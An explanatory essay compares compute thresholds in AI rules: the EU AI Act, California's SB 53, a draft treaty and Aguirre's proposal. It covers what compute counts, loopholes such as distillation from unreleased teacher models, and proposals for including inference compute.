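Some compute limits prohibit anything above them, while others only impose duties on developers who exceed them. The law article describes the second kind as a filter that identifies models that deserve a closer look. Such a filter can be useful even if it is fairly inaccurate, because the tests that follow measure what a model can do. A prohibition has to be much more accurate, because a limit set too low bans harmless models and one set too high permits dangerous models that may never be tested.

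| Rule | Limit | What counts | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Training before release, including fine-tuning and private synthetic data | Extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Extra duties |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | Each run that changes the weights | Prohibited |
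| Aguirre's proposal | A cap on training compute, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for inference | Training compute and the rate of inference | Prohibited |

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the model's developer must then test it, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the threshold suggests. The Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. This power partly makes up for what the FLOP count misses, including cases like DeepSeek-R1.

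The EU amended the Act in 2026, and according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that October, it will take full effect in 2028. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

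The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, as a general rule, developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. The rule also covers the kind of search AlphaGo Zero used to produce its games. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

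But the exceptions leave out much of the inherited work described above. Developers need not count:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the training of teacher models used in distillation
- separate models that score outputs during training
- research that helps only through lessons people learn from it

Read literally, the Commission's exception would let a company use 10²⁵ FLOP to generate data, publish the data, and then train on them without counting any of that compute. The Commission makes the exception because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text.

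The exception for teachers can matter even more. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher with 500 billion parameters. It then trains a student with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of public text, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher generates another trillion tokens for the student, which takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on those adds about 10²³. The student's count is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold of 10²⁵, although training its teacher took ten times that threshold. If the company had started from the teacher's weights instead of text it generated, the teacher's training would have counted in full.

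Pistillo and Villalobos warned about this method before the guidelines appeared, and called a teacher that its developer never releases "incognito". They recommended applying the duties to a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold. They also suggested a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, because distillation can reduce the compute needed by about that factor. The *General FAQ* might also bring an incognito teacher under the rules, because it treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in an internal process essential to a product. It is unclear whether writing training data counts as such a process.

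California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's, but it explicitly counts compute used to change a model after its original training. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but mentions neither teacher models nor inference by users. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes a cumulative count of training and later changes.

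Developers that exceed the California threshold must make disclosures, but the law doesn't limit the scale of training. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents.

### Limits that forbid

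The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than some existing models used. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but further training of them would count as post-training, with a limit of 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² would need approval from inspectors, who could see all the code and training data. The inspectors could therefore notice if a developer was training on the outputs of a larger model, even though the treaty's definition of a training run doesn't mention generating data.

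The treaty's limits, as drafted, apply to each run separately. Twenty runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model would each stay below the post-training limit but total 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could refuse to approve the series, so the treaty relies on their judgement as well as on the compute limits.

The treaty also limits the hardware that anyone may operate without monitoring to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At full speed, they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to reach 10²². This limit on the rate of computation makes a limit on the total easier to enforce.

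Aguirre's proposal caps training compute and also limits the rate of inference. The training cap limits the knowledge a system starts with. The rate limit prevents sudden bursts of activity and restricts how many copies can work at full speed, but it does little to restrict work spread over months. A system running at the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours, and the total could keep growing until the licences built into its chips ran out.

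Treaty advocates disagree widely about where to set the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. It also reports disagreement about whether to count only pre-training or to include post-training and inference. What is counted can matter as much as the number, since the extra inference in Ord's example spans a factor of 1,000 in equivalent training compute.

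### Adding inference to a training threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for inference by converting it into an equivalent amount of training compute. They estimate that, for most tasks, regulators could treat a model trained with 10²³ FLOP and deployed with 1,000 times the usual inference like one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. But the conversion rate varies greatly between tasks, so a single rate would overstate the danger of some models and understate that of others.

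Ord suggests a simpler rule with two thresholds. Models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training would be covered automatically, and those above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, would be covered if their developers had trained them to use long reasoning. Regulators would not have to monitor every user, but they would have to decide what kind of post-training qualifies, and Ord concedes that this would blur the clear line that makes thresholds attractive.

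Rules that cover inference also have to account for how people use a model, because that determines how much compute inference takes. Two companies can run identical weights, one using up to 1,000 tokens per answer and the other up to a million. Ord points out in his original essay that training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would also have to regulate their uses.

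Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can choose and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Regulators would then not need an exchange rate between training and inference compute, because the test would measure their combined effect. This is probably the most practical of the proposals, but it suits a threshold that triggers duties better than one that imposes a ban, since the test requires a finished model. Ord notes that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

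A declared budget limits use only if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can enforce it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can set a higher budget, make thousands of attempts, or connect the model to a program that calls it for weeks. The poster suggests that developers of such models publish the relevant information alongside the weights, which would inform users but not restrict them. A useful test of these models would have to use as much inference as a determined user could afford, and that amount grows as computing gets cheaper.
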